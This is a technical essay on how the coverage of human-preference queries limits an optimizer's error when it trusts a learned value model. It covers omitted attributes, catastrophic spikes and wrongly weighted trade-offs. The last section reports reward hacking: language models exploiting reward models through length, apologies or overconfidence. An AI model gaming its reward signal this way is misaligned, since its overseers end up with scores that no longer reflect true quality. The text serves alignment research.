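If every failure can be triggered by six or fewer conditions, a covering array of strength six is nearly as good as testing every combination. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this "effectively exhaustive" testing, but cautions that it cannot guarantee finding every defect. A device with 20 inputs and ten values for each has 10²⁰ combinations, but Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that covers every pair of input values in 180 tests. They estimate that covering every set of four values would take about 20,000.

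Their argument requires that each input have a small number of distinct values, or of ranges within which the software behaves the same way, and that the order of events not matter. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures*, also found that Mandelbugs, which are hard to reproduce, tend to need more conditions than other bugs.

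The 1996 loss of the Ariane 5 rocket shows another limit. A single condition triggered the failure, a horizontal velocity higher than the older Ariane 4 ever reached. Tests limited to Ariane 4's normal speeds would have missed it, even if they covered every combination with the other factors. A survey has the same weakness if an optimizer can push a factor beyond the most extreme level the survey includes.

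### Why human values may need more

Steiner and colleagues regard interactions of three or more factors as rarely important in surveys, which gives some reason to expect simple patterns. But there is no strong reason to expect the software result to carry over to values. Programmers write code as a series of checks, each usually involving only a few variables, and people's judgments need not have that structure.

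Suppose people call a future good if it is peaceful, prosperous, free and reversible, and bad otherwise. Across the 16 combinations of these qualities, main effects account for 27 percent of the variation in judgments, two-way interactions for 40 percent, and three- and four-way interactions for the remaining third. A value model with only main effects would score a future with three of the qualities 60 percent as high as a future with all four, even though people would call the first future bad.

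The software evidence also comes largely from failures that people ran into during testing or normal use. If each setting has three equally common levels, a failure that needs particular levels of two settings turns up in one configuration out of nine, while one that needs particular levels of ten settings turns up in one out of 59,049. The code could therefore contain many complicated failures that are rarely reported. But an optimizer that searches thoroughly for the highest score will probably find a configuration that the value model badly overrates, even if it is only one in 59,049.

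Interactions may also matter most near the futures the optimizer selects. If ratings change smoothly, a small change in any one factor has almost no effect near the best future, just as the ground is flat at the top of a hill. Most of the remaining differences in ratings come from curvature and interactions, which a main-effects design does not measure.

### What each strength can estimate

For the running example, a complete value model needs 81 numbers: a baseline, 8 for main effects, 24 for two-way interactions, 32 for three-way interactions and 16 for four-way interactions. A balanced design, in which every combination of *t* levels appears equally often, can separate only some of them.

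| Strength | Scenarios | Triples covered | What it can estimate | What has to be zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 36 of 108 | Main effects | All interactions |
| 3 | 27 | 108 of 108 | Main effects, plus mixtures of two-way interactions | Three-way and four-way interactions |
| 4 | 81 | 108 of 108 | All main effects and interactions | Nothing among these four factors |

Twenty-seven scenarios cover every triple but are too few to separate all the two-way interactions, because the baseline, main effects and two-way interactions together make 33 numbers to estimate. An unbalanced set of 33 well-chosen scenarios could separate them if all larger interactions were zero, although the estimates would be imprecise. A team with a moderate budget could start with those 33 scenarios and use some of its remaining queries on triples they don't cover, to check whether the model predicts them.

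Even the full model of 81 numbers leaves out reversibility. Adding it as a fifth factor with two levels would double the model to 162 numbers. A team that never varies reversibility in effect assumes that the 81 added numbers are zero, which are the main effect of reversibility and its interactions with every combination of the original factors.

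## Conditions under which coverage limits an optimizer's error

If no factor is missing and a few exact conditions hold, spreading queries widely enough to make the covering radius small limits how much an optimizer can lose by trusting the value model.

### A limit on the loss

Suppose every future has a true value, meaning the rating people would give it if they fully understood it. Four numbers then matter:

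- *a* is the most that true value changes per unit of distance.
- *b* is the most that the value model's score changes per unit of distance.
- *e* is the value model's largest error at any query.
- *r* is the covering radius, measured over every option open to the optimizer.

The value model's error at any option is at most (*a* + *b*)*r* + *e*. At the nearest query, the score and the true value differ by at most *e*. The option is at most *r* away from that query, and over that distance the true value changes by at most *ar* and the score by at most *br*, so the gap between them grows by at most (*a* + *b*)*r*.

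If every option's score is within *E* of its true value, an optimizer that picks the highest score loses at most 2*E* compared with the best option. This is because the best option's score is at most *E* below its true value, the chosen option scores at least as high, and the chosen option's true value is at most *E* below its score. If the optimizer settles for a score *s* points below the maximum, it can lose up to *s* more.

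The 21 candidates on a line from the discussion of clustering are a good test. People rate the futures at 0, 4 and 20 as 2, 6 and −10 respectively, so *a* is 1. The value model gives each candidate the rating of its nearest query, so the score doesn't change between the two and *b* can be 0. Equilbey notes that the core-set bound also needs smoothness only between each item and its nearest labelled item. The ratings are exact, so *e* is 0.

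| Queries at | Radius | Limit on error | Largest actual error | Limit on loss | Largest actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 0 and 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 16 |

The error reaches its limit in both rows, but the loss is only half its possible maximum of 2*E*. To reach that maximum, the model must underestimate the best option by *E* and overestimate the chosen one by *E*. With queries at 0 and 20, it only underestimates the best option, and with queries at 0 and 4, it only overestimates the outlier.

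### Four conditions and how to check them

| Condition | What a team can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The distance includes every dimension that matters | Whether futures at distance zero get different ratings | Whether people care about something that no description mentions |
| Values change smoothly | The size of *b*, and a minimum for *a* | A maximum for *a* |
| The optimizer's options lie in the covered region | How far each option is from the nearest query | Differences that the distance leaves out |
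| People judge the queries accurately | Whether they agree with themselves and each other | Mistakes that everyone makes |

The smoothness condition also fails if the distance omits something that matters. For example, the reversible and irreversible versions of 3-1-1-3 are at distance zero in the original four factors. If people value the two versions differently, no finite *a* satisfies the condition.

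Ratings can prove that values are steep but not that they are smooth, because there could always be a steeper drop between queries. For example, two queries 0.1 apart with ratings of 3 and 8 show that *a* is at least 50. Changing the units of distance doesn't help, because halving every distance halves *r* but doubles *a* and *b*.

The team can work out *b* because it has the value model, but the result may be too large to be useful. The limit Sener and Savarese derived for the image networks they used contains a constant raised to the power of the number of layers. If that constant were 2, twenty layers would contribute a factor of about a million.

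The third condition is the easiest to enforce, since the team can reject any option farther than *r* from every query. Without such a restriction, there may be no guarantee. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that if the training data never reach some region, two possible sets of true labels can agree on all the data and disagree throughout that region, so no learner can be right about both. Near the edge of the region, smoothness still limits the error to (*a* + *b*)*D* + *e* at a distance *D* from the nearest query, so the model becomes less trustworthy gradually.

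The error *e* includes both how poorly the model fits people's answers and how far those answers are from what people really value. The team can measure the model's fit, but it can only partly measure the error in the answers, by repeating questions. If the model scores every future 3 points too high, the optimizer still makes the same choice, so the team can subtract any constant error before measuring *e*. This matters for queries that ask people to compare two futures, because comparisons show only differences in value.

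### The cost of more dimensions

Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, so a future is a point in a cube with one dimension per factor. Let the distance between two futures be their difference on the factor where they differ most. With a radius of 0.1, each query covers a small cube 0.2 wide, and five of these fit along each side of the full cube.

| Factors | Queries needed for a radius of 0.1 |
|---|---|
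| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 125 |
| 4 | 625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |
| 20 | About 95 trillion |

No other arrangement needs fewer queries, because the small cubes already fill the space without overlapping. At two minutes per query, one person would need 37 years without sleep to answer the queries for ten factors. An ordinary number of queries achieves very little in ten dimensions. One query in the centre gives a radius of 0.5, and 1,024 queries reduce it only to 0.25.

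Even 125 queries in three dimensions give a weak guarantee. If true ratings range from 0 to 10, *a* must be at least 10, because no two points in the cube are more than 1 apart. If *a* and *b* are both 10 and every answer is perfect, the error is at most 2 points and the loss at most 4. To limit the loss to 1 point, the team would need a radius of 0.025, and therefore 8,000 queries. In ten dimensions, 1,024 queries limit the loss only to 10 points, which is the whole scale.

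Zhao finds the same growth when approximating functions. If a function of *d* variables changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, a grid that captures it to within ε needs on the order of (ρ/ε)^*d* cells. Zhao argues that this growth comes from the problem itself rather than the proof, because a function that is only required to be continuous can vary independently in many small regions, and any method that limits the error everywhere has to inspect them all.

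### When fewer queries are enough

Fewer queries are needed if futures or values have more structure. For example, ten factors might vary together so closely that three numbers nearly determine a future. The queries then only have to cover a three-dimensional surface inside the ten-dimensional cube. But this coverage limits the optimizer's error only if the optimizer also stays on that surface, and it may score higher by combining levels that have never occurred together.

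People might also care about only three of the ten factors. If the team knows which three, 125 queries are enough. If it doesn't, a three-factor value model may fit the answers using the wrong factors. The team can safely prevent this by covering every group of six factors, because a group of six can hold the three right factors and any three wrong ones. Such a covering array needs at least 15,625 queries, still far below 9.8 million.

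A parametric value model, which has a fixed formula and a limited set of unknown numbers, can reduce the number of ratings needed much further. A linear model of ten factors has ten weights and a baseline. If values are linear in the factors, eleven accurate and well-chosen ratings determine the model, which is then correct everywhere, even outside the cube. Adding a term for the product of each pair of factors raises the number of ratings to 56.

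The limit on the optimizer's error now depends on the formula being correct, as it earlier depended on smoothness. For example, the main-effects model of the eight futures fitted its four answers perfectly and still ranked total surveillance highest. If the formula might be wrong, the team should reserve some queries to test it, preferably on futures close to those the optimizer would choose.

### The coverage coefficient

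Research on preference learning defines coverage differently, by how often outcomes occur. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of how often the optimizer produces an outcome to how often the queries contained it. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines it this way for an agent's situations and actions.

If the coefficient is *C*, the value model's average error on the optimizer's choices is at most *C* times its average error on the queries. This holds because an average weights each outcome's error by its frequency, and no outcome is more than *C* times as frequent among the optimizer's choices as among the queries.

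Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, one kind of future makes up 0.1 percent of the queries, and the optimizer always picks that kind. The coefficient is then at least 1,000, and more if the optimizer favours particular versions of it. At a coefficient of 1,000, an average error of 0.0005 on the queries allows an average error of 0.5 on the optimizer's choices. This happens if the model is off by 0.5 on the rare kind and perfect on all other queries. A test on 300 held-out queries would include none of the rare kind 74 percent of the time, and would then show no error.

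Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, describe coverage as an amplification factor for the reward model's error. Their coefficient is the square root of the average squared ratio, and they multiply it by the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight. In the example, the coefficient is about 32 and the root-mean-square error about 0.016, so the limit is again 0.5. If the model were off by 0.0005 on every query, their limit would fall to 0.016, while the largest-ratio version would still give 0.5. Tang and colleagues caution that comparisons between responses typically don't reveal this error directly.

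A team that doesn't know what the optimizer will pick can protect itself by asking about every option equally often. According to Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, the lowest ratio the team can guarantee is the number of options. Equal frequencies therefore keep the coefficient at or below 81 for the 81 configurations, and at or below 59,049 for 59,049 configurations, whatever the optimizer does. Jiang and Xie also explain that the ratios multiply when people judge whole sequences of decisions. An optimizer that makes each of ten choices twice as often as the queries did can reach a coefficient of 1,024.

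If the optimizer produces something the queries could never have contained, the coefficient is infinite and the inequality places no limit on the error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof that if the best policy has an infinite coefficient, no algorithm can guarantee improving on the behaviour that produced the data.

A parametric model can also limit an optimizer's error. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by how widely the features vary instead of how often each response occurs, and notes that the resulting coefficient can be much smaller. Suppose a model has one unknown weight, half the queries are at −1 on a scale, half are at 1, and the optimizer picks 3. The ratio of frequencies is infinite because nobody asked about 3. But an error in the weight causes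 an error three times as large at 3 as at either query, so the squared error there is only nine times the average on the queries. The paper also describes a G-optimal design, which chooses comparisons to limit the largest uncertainty. Using this design removes the coefficient from the paper's guarantee.

Coverage limits an optimizer's error only for features that vary in the queries. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) points out that if the query pool misses a feature direction the best policy uses, no choice of labels can recover that direction. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) notes that strict feature coverage often does not hold in practice.

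### Cautious and limited optimizers

A small error on the optimizer's choices doesn't guarantee that they are good, because the model may have underrated something better. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, prove limits on the loss for two kinds of optimizer. A greedy optimizer takes the highest score. A pessimistic one first subtracts a penalty from each option, which is larger for options that are rarer in the data. If γ is the root-mean-square error, after removing any constant, the limits are

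greedy loss ≤ 2γ √(*C*_all − 1)

pessimistic loss ≤ 2γ √(*C*_best − 1)

Here *C*_best depends on how often the data contain the best option, and *C*_all depends on how often they contain the rarest option that any value model under consideration could rank first.

Suppose γ is 0.01, the best future makes up 10 percent of the queries, and a future that makes up only 0.1 percent would rank first under some candidate value model. Then *C*_best is 10, *C*_all is 1,000, and the error limits are 0.06 for the pessimistic optimizer and 0.63 for the greedy one. The pessimistic optimizer subtracts 0.03 from the best future's score and 0.32 from the rare future's score, so it picks the rare future only if that future scores much higher before the subtraction.

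The penalty depends on γ and on how often the data contain each option. A team that chose its own queries knows the frequencies, but it has to estimate γ, and a few held-out queries may miss the rare futures with the largest errors. Pessimism also gives only a weak guarantee if the best future is rare in the queries, because *C*_best is then large.

No algorithm can avoid this dependence entirely. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that any method of choosing responses with an imperfect reward model will, in some cases, lose at least √*C*/4 times the model's root-mean-square error. If *C* is 1,000 and the error is 0.01, the loss in those cases is at least about 0.08.

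Engineers can also cap the coefficient by limiting the search. Suppose an optimizer draws *N* options from the source that supplied the queries and takes the one with the highest score. It can't produce any option more than *N* times as often as the source does, so the coefficient is at most *N*. Huang and colleagues tested this method on school mathematics problems. As *N* grew, accuracy rose and then declined, although the reward model's scores kept rising. Their pessimistic method avoided the decline.

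### Distance and frequency

| | Covering radius | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | The distance from each option to its nearest query | The frequency of each outcome under the optimizer and in the queries |
| What it limits | The largest error on any option | The average error on the optimizer's choices |
| What it assumes about values | They change smoothly with distance | Nothing |
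| What makes it fail | An option far from every query, or a sudden change in value | An outcome that the queries rarely or never contain |
| Effect of asking about one kind of future more often | None, once a query is close enough | A lower coefficient if the optimizer favours that kind |

A set of queries can do well on covering radius and badly on the coefficient, or the reverse. One query about a rare kind of future may be enough to keep the covering radius small, but if it is the only one among 10,000 and the optimizer always picks that kind of future, the coefficient is at least 10,000. The reverse can happen because the coefficient describes the source of the queries rather than the particular ones a team draws. If 0.1 percent of a source's queries are about the rare kind, a random draw of 1,000 will include none of them 37 percent of the time.

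The covering radius suits a team that plans its queries before it has an optimizer. Once the team can see what the optimizer tends to choose, the coefficient is more useful, and the team can lower it by asking people about some of those choices.

The coefficient is hard to use alone when the futures are written texts. An optimizer will almost never produce exactly the same paragraph as a query, so the ratio for individual texts is enormous or infinite. The team has to sort texts into kinds and assume that the value model's error is similar within each kind, which is a version of the smoothness condition.

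Sorting texts into kinds can only lower the ratio, so it may hide a gap in coverage. If every description implies a reversible arrangement and the optimizer picks an irreversible one, the true coefficient is infinite and the loss could be catastrophic, even if the coefficient for the 81 configurations is only 81.

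## Dimensions left out and trade-offs learned wrongly

All the selection methods described so far treat two futures as near-perfect substitutes if they differ only in a dimension the team left out. One example is the reversible and permanent versions of 3-1-1-3, the world of leisure, equality, privacy and very long lives. If neither the factors nor the embedding captures that difference, the methods handle the pair as follows.

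| Method | How it treats the two versions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K-center | The distance between them is 0 | After a query about one, the other is the last thing it would pick |
| K-medoids and probability cover | A query about one fully covers the other | A second query adds nothing |
| DPP | Any set containing both has a determinant of 0 | It never selects both |
| Scenario matrix or morphological field | They belong to the same cell | The storyteller writes one of them |
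| Factorial design or covering array | They are the same combination of levels | The design is complete without the second |

### Why more answers don't help

The value model gets the same input for both versions, so it gives them the same score. As answers accumulate, that score approaches the average rating of whichever versions respondents had in mind.

Suppose people would rate the reversible version 9 and the permanent one 2, and nine in ten respondents picture the reversible one. The average is then 8.3, with a standard error of 0.21 points for 100 answers and 0.02 for 10,000. Collecting more answers makes the team more certain of the average, but it remains 6.3 points too high for the permanent version. One respondent in ten gives a 2, but the team could easily attribute that to differences in taste.

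A small covering radius doesn't limit the optimizer's error here, because two futures at distance zero have different values. But a value model that scores both futures equally doesn't directly push the optimizer toward the bad one, so the optimizer might choose the good one by luck. Whether it does depends on how much it would have to give up on the dimensions the model includes to preserve the omitted one.

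### Attributes that compete for resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world described by several attributes, such as health or leisure. People want more of each, but every attribute uses up limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The optimizer maximizes a proxy in place of the true value function, and the proxy depends on only some of the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state.

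To prove this, suppose the optimizer stopped while some unmentioned attribute was still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free resources without changing the proxy's score. Using those resources to increase a mentioned attribute would raise the score, so the optimizer had not yet maximized it.

Keeping an arrangement reversible probably takes resources away from other goals. It means holding elections, training people who could run things differently, and leaving some resources uncommitted. An optimizer that scores only work, wealth, privacy and lifespan could divert all of those resources to improving those four. The arrangement would then become permanent, even though the scoring didn't favor permanence.

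### Three units of resource

A small example shows how much harm this does. Suppose there are three units of some resource to divide among *x*, *y* and *h*, and the true value of a division is

ln *x* + ln *y* + ln *h*

The best division gives one unit to each, for a value of 0. If every query holds *h* at 1 and varies only *x* and *y*, a value model can learn ln *x* + ln *y* perfectly and pass any test on held-out queries. The optimizer then sets *x* and *y* to nearly 1.5 each, and the true value falls without limit as *h* approaches zero.

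If the true value is instead √*x* + √*y* + √*h*, the optimizer makes the same choice, but the value falls only from 3 to 2.45. The table leaves out the constant that *h* contributed to the ratings.

| *h* | *x* and *y* each | Score, logarithms | True value, logarithms | Score, square roots | True value, square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 0.74 | −1.56 | 2.41 | 2.72 |
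| 0.01 | 1.495 | 0.80 | −3.80 | 2.45 | 2.55 |
| 0.001 | 1.4995 | 0.81 | −6.10 | 2.45 | 2.48 |
| approaching 0 | 1.5 | 0.81 | falls without limit | 2.45 | 2.45 |

The harm therefore depends on how people trade off *x*, *y* and *h*, particularly on whether plenty of *x* and *y* can make up for having no *h*. The team can't learn this from queries that never vary *h*.

With logarithms, most of the loss in true value comes from the last small gains in score. Moving from *h* = 0.01 to *h* = 0.001 raises the score by 0.006 and lowers the true value by 2.3. An optimizer that stopped 0.07 below the maximum score would end near *h* = 0.1 and lose only 1.56 points of true value.

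Leaving *h* out could also be harmless if every query used exactly three units and everything not spent on *x* and *y* went to *h*, because *x* and *y* would then determine *h*. Ratings would peak at *x* = *y* = 1, and a flexible value model could learn this without a column for *h*. But the optimizer would have to follow the same rule. If it could set *x* and *y* to 1 and spend the third unit on something nobody wants, the value model would give that the top score too.

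### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimization can push true value below any level, as it does with logarithms, when two conditions hold. The first is that, for any chosen level of value, moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. (Formally, the set of feasible states above each level of value is compact.) The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The logarithmic example meets both conditions if the attributes are measured on a logarithmic scale. The square-root example does not, because *h* cannot go below zero and a world with no *h* is still worth 2.45.

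The paper's own example is more like the square roots. A company recommends content and cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If the company starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement and 6.8 each of diversity and well-being, the total is 17.6. As the optimizer shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, where all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, where diversity and well-being are zero. It goes no lower because, in this formula, a negative amount of diversity counts as much toward the limit as a positive one.

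A team that looked only at the early results would conclude that the proxy works, because everyone is better off until the attributes are in balance. The proxy's score doesn't show when that changes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to have the optimizer keep every unmentioned attribute fixed, so that it can do no harm through them. In the logarithmic example, starting from *x* = 0.5, *y* = 1.5 and *h* = 1, it would make *x* and *y* equal, which raises the true value from −0.29 to 0. They admit that it is hard to make a machine hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed. The second is to replace the proxy at regular intervals, as people see how the world has changed and which attributes now matter most.

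### Is the omitted-attribute model too narrow?

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the proof that unmentioned attributes fall to their minimum but criticizes the rest of the argument. One objection is that leaving out attributes is only one way to build a proxy. A proxy can also include every attribute but combine them too simply, such as in an unweighted sum instead of a weighted one, or it can measure something else that merely correlates with what people want.

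Neth also argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because it guarantees a large loss only if the minimum is low enough, which it may not be. In one of Neth's examples, the condition holds, yet optimizing the proxy raises true value from 4 to about 4.25. The condition is also too strong because it excludes any value function with a floor. There may well be a limit to how bad things can get, and optimizing a proxy can still do serious harm without reaching that limit.

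Neth proposes two simpler conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in the best possible states, at least one attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum. Optimizing the proxy then misses the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every state that minimizes it is worse than today's. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if nobody had optimized anything.

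The square-root example shows the difference between Minimal Balance and Actual Balance. Minimal Balance holds because the best division has *h* = 1. Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the starting point. If the starting division is one unit each, the optimizer lowers the value from 3 to 2.45. If it is 0.1, 0.1 and 2.8, the optimizer raises the value from 2.31 to 2.45, even though it reduces *h* to zero.

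Actual Balance is the more useful condition for a team writing queries, because people can answer a version of it directly. The team could ask whether any combination of work, wealth, privacy and lifespan would make up for an arrangement that nobody can ever change. If most people say no, leaving out reversibility is dangerous. People only have to say whether a future is better or worse than the present, so the team doesn't need a rating scale. However, someone has to think of reversibility before the team can ask about it, and the result concerns only where optimization ends up, not how soon it gets there.

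### A spike too thin to find

Even a value model that leaves nothing out can fail. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) suppose that engineers test a value model before giving it to an optimizer, and that the test guarantees the model closely matches people's true values across nearly all possible worlds. They call a value model catastrophic if optimizing it hard enough always drives true value to its lowest possible level.

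The argument begins with a finite number of worlds, each scored from 0 to 1. If people regard none of them as perfect, a single error can make the value model catastrophic, because it can give the worst world a score of 1 and score every other world correctly. In the running example, the model could be right about 80 of the 81 configurations and still be catastrophic. Perfect worlds help a little, since if people gave five of the 81 a score of 1, a catastrophic model would have to be wrong about at least six.

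A team could check all 81 configurations, so Cross and colleagues turn to worlds described by continuous quantities, which no team could check exhaustively. To pass the test, a value model may differ from the true values by more than a small tolerance in only a small share of sampled worlds. They prove that a catastrophic value model can pass no matter how small the tolerance and the share are, and they build such a model from the true value function in three steps.

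1. Trim the highest and lowest values slightly, by less than the tolerance, so that no world scores exactly 0 or 1.
2. At a world with the lowest true value, add a narrow spike that rises to 1.
3. Somewhere else, add a narrow dip that falls to 0, so that the scores still use the whole scale.

Making the spike and the dip thinner reduces the share of worlds where the two functions disagree, so some width is always narrow enough to pass. The optimizer moves toward the only world that scores 1, which is the worst one. The proof holds for any sampling distribution over worlds that has a probability density, so spreading the queries differently would not avoid the problem.

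The spike conflicts with the smoothness condition on coverage. A thin spike has to be steep, so a limit on how fast scores can change also limits how thin a spike can be. Suppose neither true values nor scores change by more than 4 per unit of distance, and the model scores every query correctly. A covering radius of 0.1 then limits the error at any world to 0.8, which rules out a spike with an error of 1. But with ten factors, achieving that radius takes about 9.8 million queries. With fewer queries, a spike could be smooth enough to meet the condition and still fit between them.

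Random testing does no better. In ten dimensions, a spike that reaches 0.1 in each direction fills about one ten-millionth of the space, so a million random tests would miss it 90 percent of the time.

### Weak optimizers and rare errors

A spike also does no damage unless the optimizer finds it. The Boltzmann optimizer, one of those Cross and colleagues describe, chooses each world with probability proportional to its initial probability times *e*^(*k* × score), where *k* measures optimizing power. Suppose one world in a hundred has a score and true value of 0.9, one in ten million is on a spike with a score of 1 and a true value of 0, and the rest have a score and true value of 0.5.

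| Optimizing power *k* | Chance of choosing the spike | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 million | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 18% | 0.74 |
| 150 | 97% | 0.03 |

The value model gives very good results with an optimizer of power 50 but disastrous ones at power 150, so a good result with a weak optimizer is poor evidence of how the model will perform with a stronger optimizer.

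This is one reason Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimization. They mention quantilizers, which choose at random from some top share of the options instead of taking the best. In this example, a quantilizer choosing from the top 1 percent would pick the spike once in 100,000 tries and a world worth 0.9 the rest of the time.

Cross and colleagues say they have proved only that catastrophic value models exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They describe their construction as not particularly natural, and expect that under a strict test the most natural value models will be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each value function. Networks seem biased towards simple functions, which might make isolated spikes rare, but there is no agreed way to turn that bias into a probability.

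### Every attribute included, at the wrong rates

Cross and colleagues also worry about less contrived value models, which they call trade-off proxies. These include every attribute people care about and score more of each as better, but trade the attributes off at different rates than people do.

An optimizer with such a proxy ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can increase unless another decreases. But it can end up anywhere on that frontier. Cross and colleagues prove that, for any level of value, some trade-off proxy leads to a state at or below that level if and only if the frontier contains such a state. In their example, a restaurant's AI optimizes for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off between them, it buys the cheapest ingredients and maximizes the number of meals.

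In the square-root example, every division that uses all three units is on the frontier. The worst of them gives everything to one attribute and is worth 1.73, less than the 2.45 that results from leaving *h* out. The proxy 2*x* + *y* + *h* leads to that worst division, although it rises with every attribute. No trade-off proxy would lead to complete catastrophe here, though, because the lowest value, 0, requires throwing all three units away.

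Leaving out an attribute is the extreme case of giving it too little weight. Suppose the true value is the sum of logarithms and the value model gives ln *h* a tenth of its proper weight. The optimizer then sets *h* to 0.14, and the true value is −1.23. With a hundredth of the proper weight, *h* is 0.015 and the true value is −3.40.

Better queries can help with a wrongly learned trade-off in a way they can't with an omitted dimension. Suppose a team asks 100 questions, half with *h* at about 0.9 and half at about 1.1, and each answer contains random noise of 1 point. The standard error of the weight on ln *h* is then 1.0, as large as the weight, so the estimate could easily come out near zero. If the questions use values of about 0.37 and 2.7 instead, the standard error falls to 0.1. Diversity methods are good at spreading queries widely along a known factor. The team should also ask people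 to choose between futures that are each better in a different respect, because asking whether more of one thing is good doesn't show how much of it people would trade for another.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Engineers can patch a missing attribute or a wrong weight once they notice it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to specify in advance to make all such patches unnecessary. They measure this in bits of information about what people value.

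They start from the observation that incompetence is usually harmless. A humanoid robot with random settings falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that pursued a random goal would rearrange the world into something that looks nothing like the present. Marklund and colleagues therefore call a result catastrophic if its average value falls below a threshold *v*, set somewhere between these two cases. Let *u* be the average value of optimizing the best goal a designer could choose with no information, plus half a standard deviation. Let *p* be the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. A safe objective then has to contain at least this many bits:

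(1/*p*) × [ *v* log₂(*v*/*u*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *u*)) ]

The part in brackets grows as one safe outcome becomes harder to identify. The factor 1/*p* accounts for the possibility that the agent can't bring about that outcome. The objective then has to rank a second safe outcome highly, and a third, until the agent reaches one it can bring about.

Suppose *v* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.001, which makes the part in brackets about 4 bits. If no particular outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the objective needs about 4 million bits. A choice between two futures supplies at most one bit, so the team would need at least 4 million answers, about a thousand times as many as it can usually collect. But a value model built on a language model probably also gets information from the human writing that the language model learned from.

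The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The objective judges outcomes only, not how the agent brings them about.
- The designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows its environment and finds the best possible strategy.
- The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other.
- The values of outcomes are independent of which ones the agent can bring about.

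The fourth assumption is by far the strongest, because a value model is useful only if judgments of some futures reveal something about others. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the chance that the agent can reach a group.

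This can greatly reduce the number of bits required. If the 81 configurations were the groups, and the agent had a one-in-ten chance of being able to reach the most attainable one, the requirement would fall from 4 million bits to 40. Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping helps much in practice, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That seems right for narrow groups, but less so for a group as broad as all the futures in which most adults have paid jobs. The result is therefore a serious warning if human values depend on countless details in unrelated ways, but a much weaker one if a few dozen factors mostly explain them, and nobody knows which description fits better.

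More hopefully, Marklund and colleagues also prove that, no matter how few bits the designer can supply, there is an objective containing only that much information that leads to better results than uninformed behaviour, provided the agent optimizes it gently enough. They add that the second assumption no longer holds if the designer keeps answering questions while the agent works, but they leave open when that would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

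### What optimizers exploit in trained reward models

Experiments on language models show the same rise and fall as the examples above. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), they compared the score from the reward model under optimization with the score from a separate reference model that the optimizer never saw. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap grew with the strength of optimization and followed a predictable curve.

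Later work suggests that the problem affects more than one training method. According to the same survey, direct preference optimization, which uses no separate reward model, deteriorates similarly when training moves the language model far from where it started. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the deterioration, but each round helps less than the one before. Reward models that reason before they answer do better on validation tests, yet this advantage often shrinks or reverses once an optimizer uses them.

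The exploited features can be trivial. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* notes that people tend to prefer long responses and reward models pick up this preference. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A value model for futures might learn to favour long descriptions or a reassuring tone.

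Penalizing such a feature can make a model worse in other ways, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against a reward model and subtracted points for length. The responses became shorter, but the language model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. When they trained without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes, not the training itself. They did four runs in each setting.

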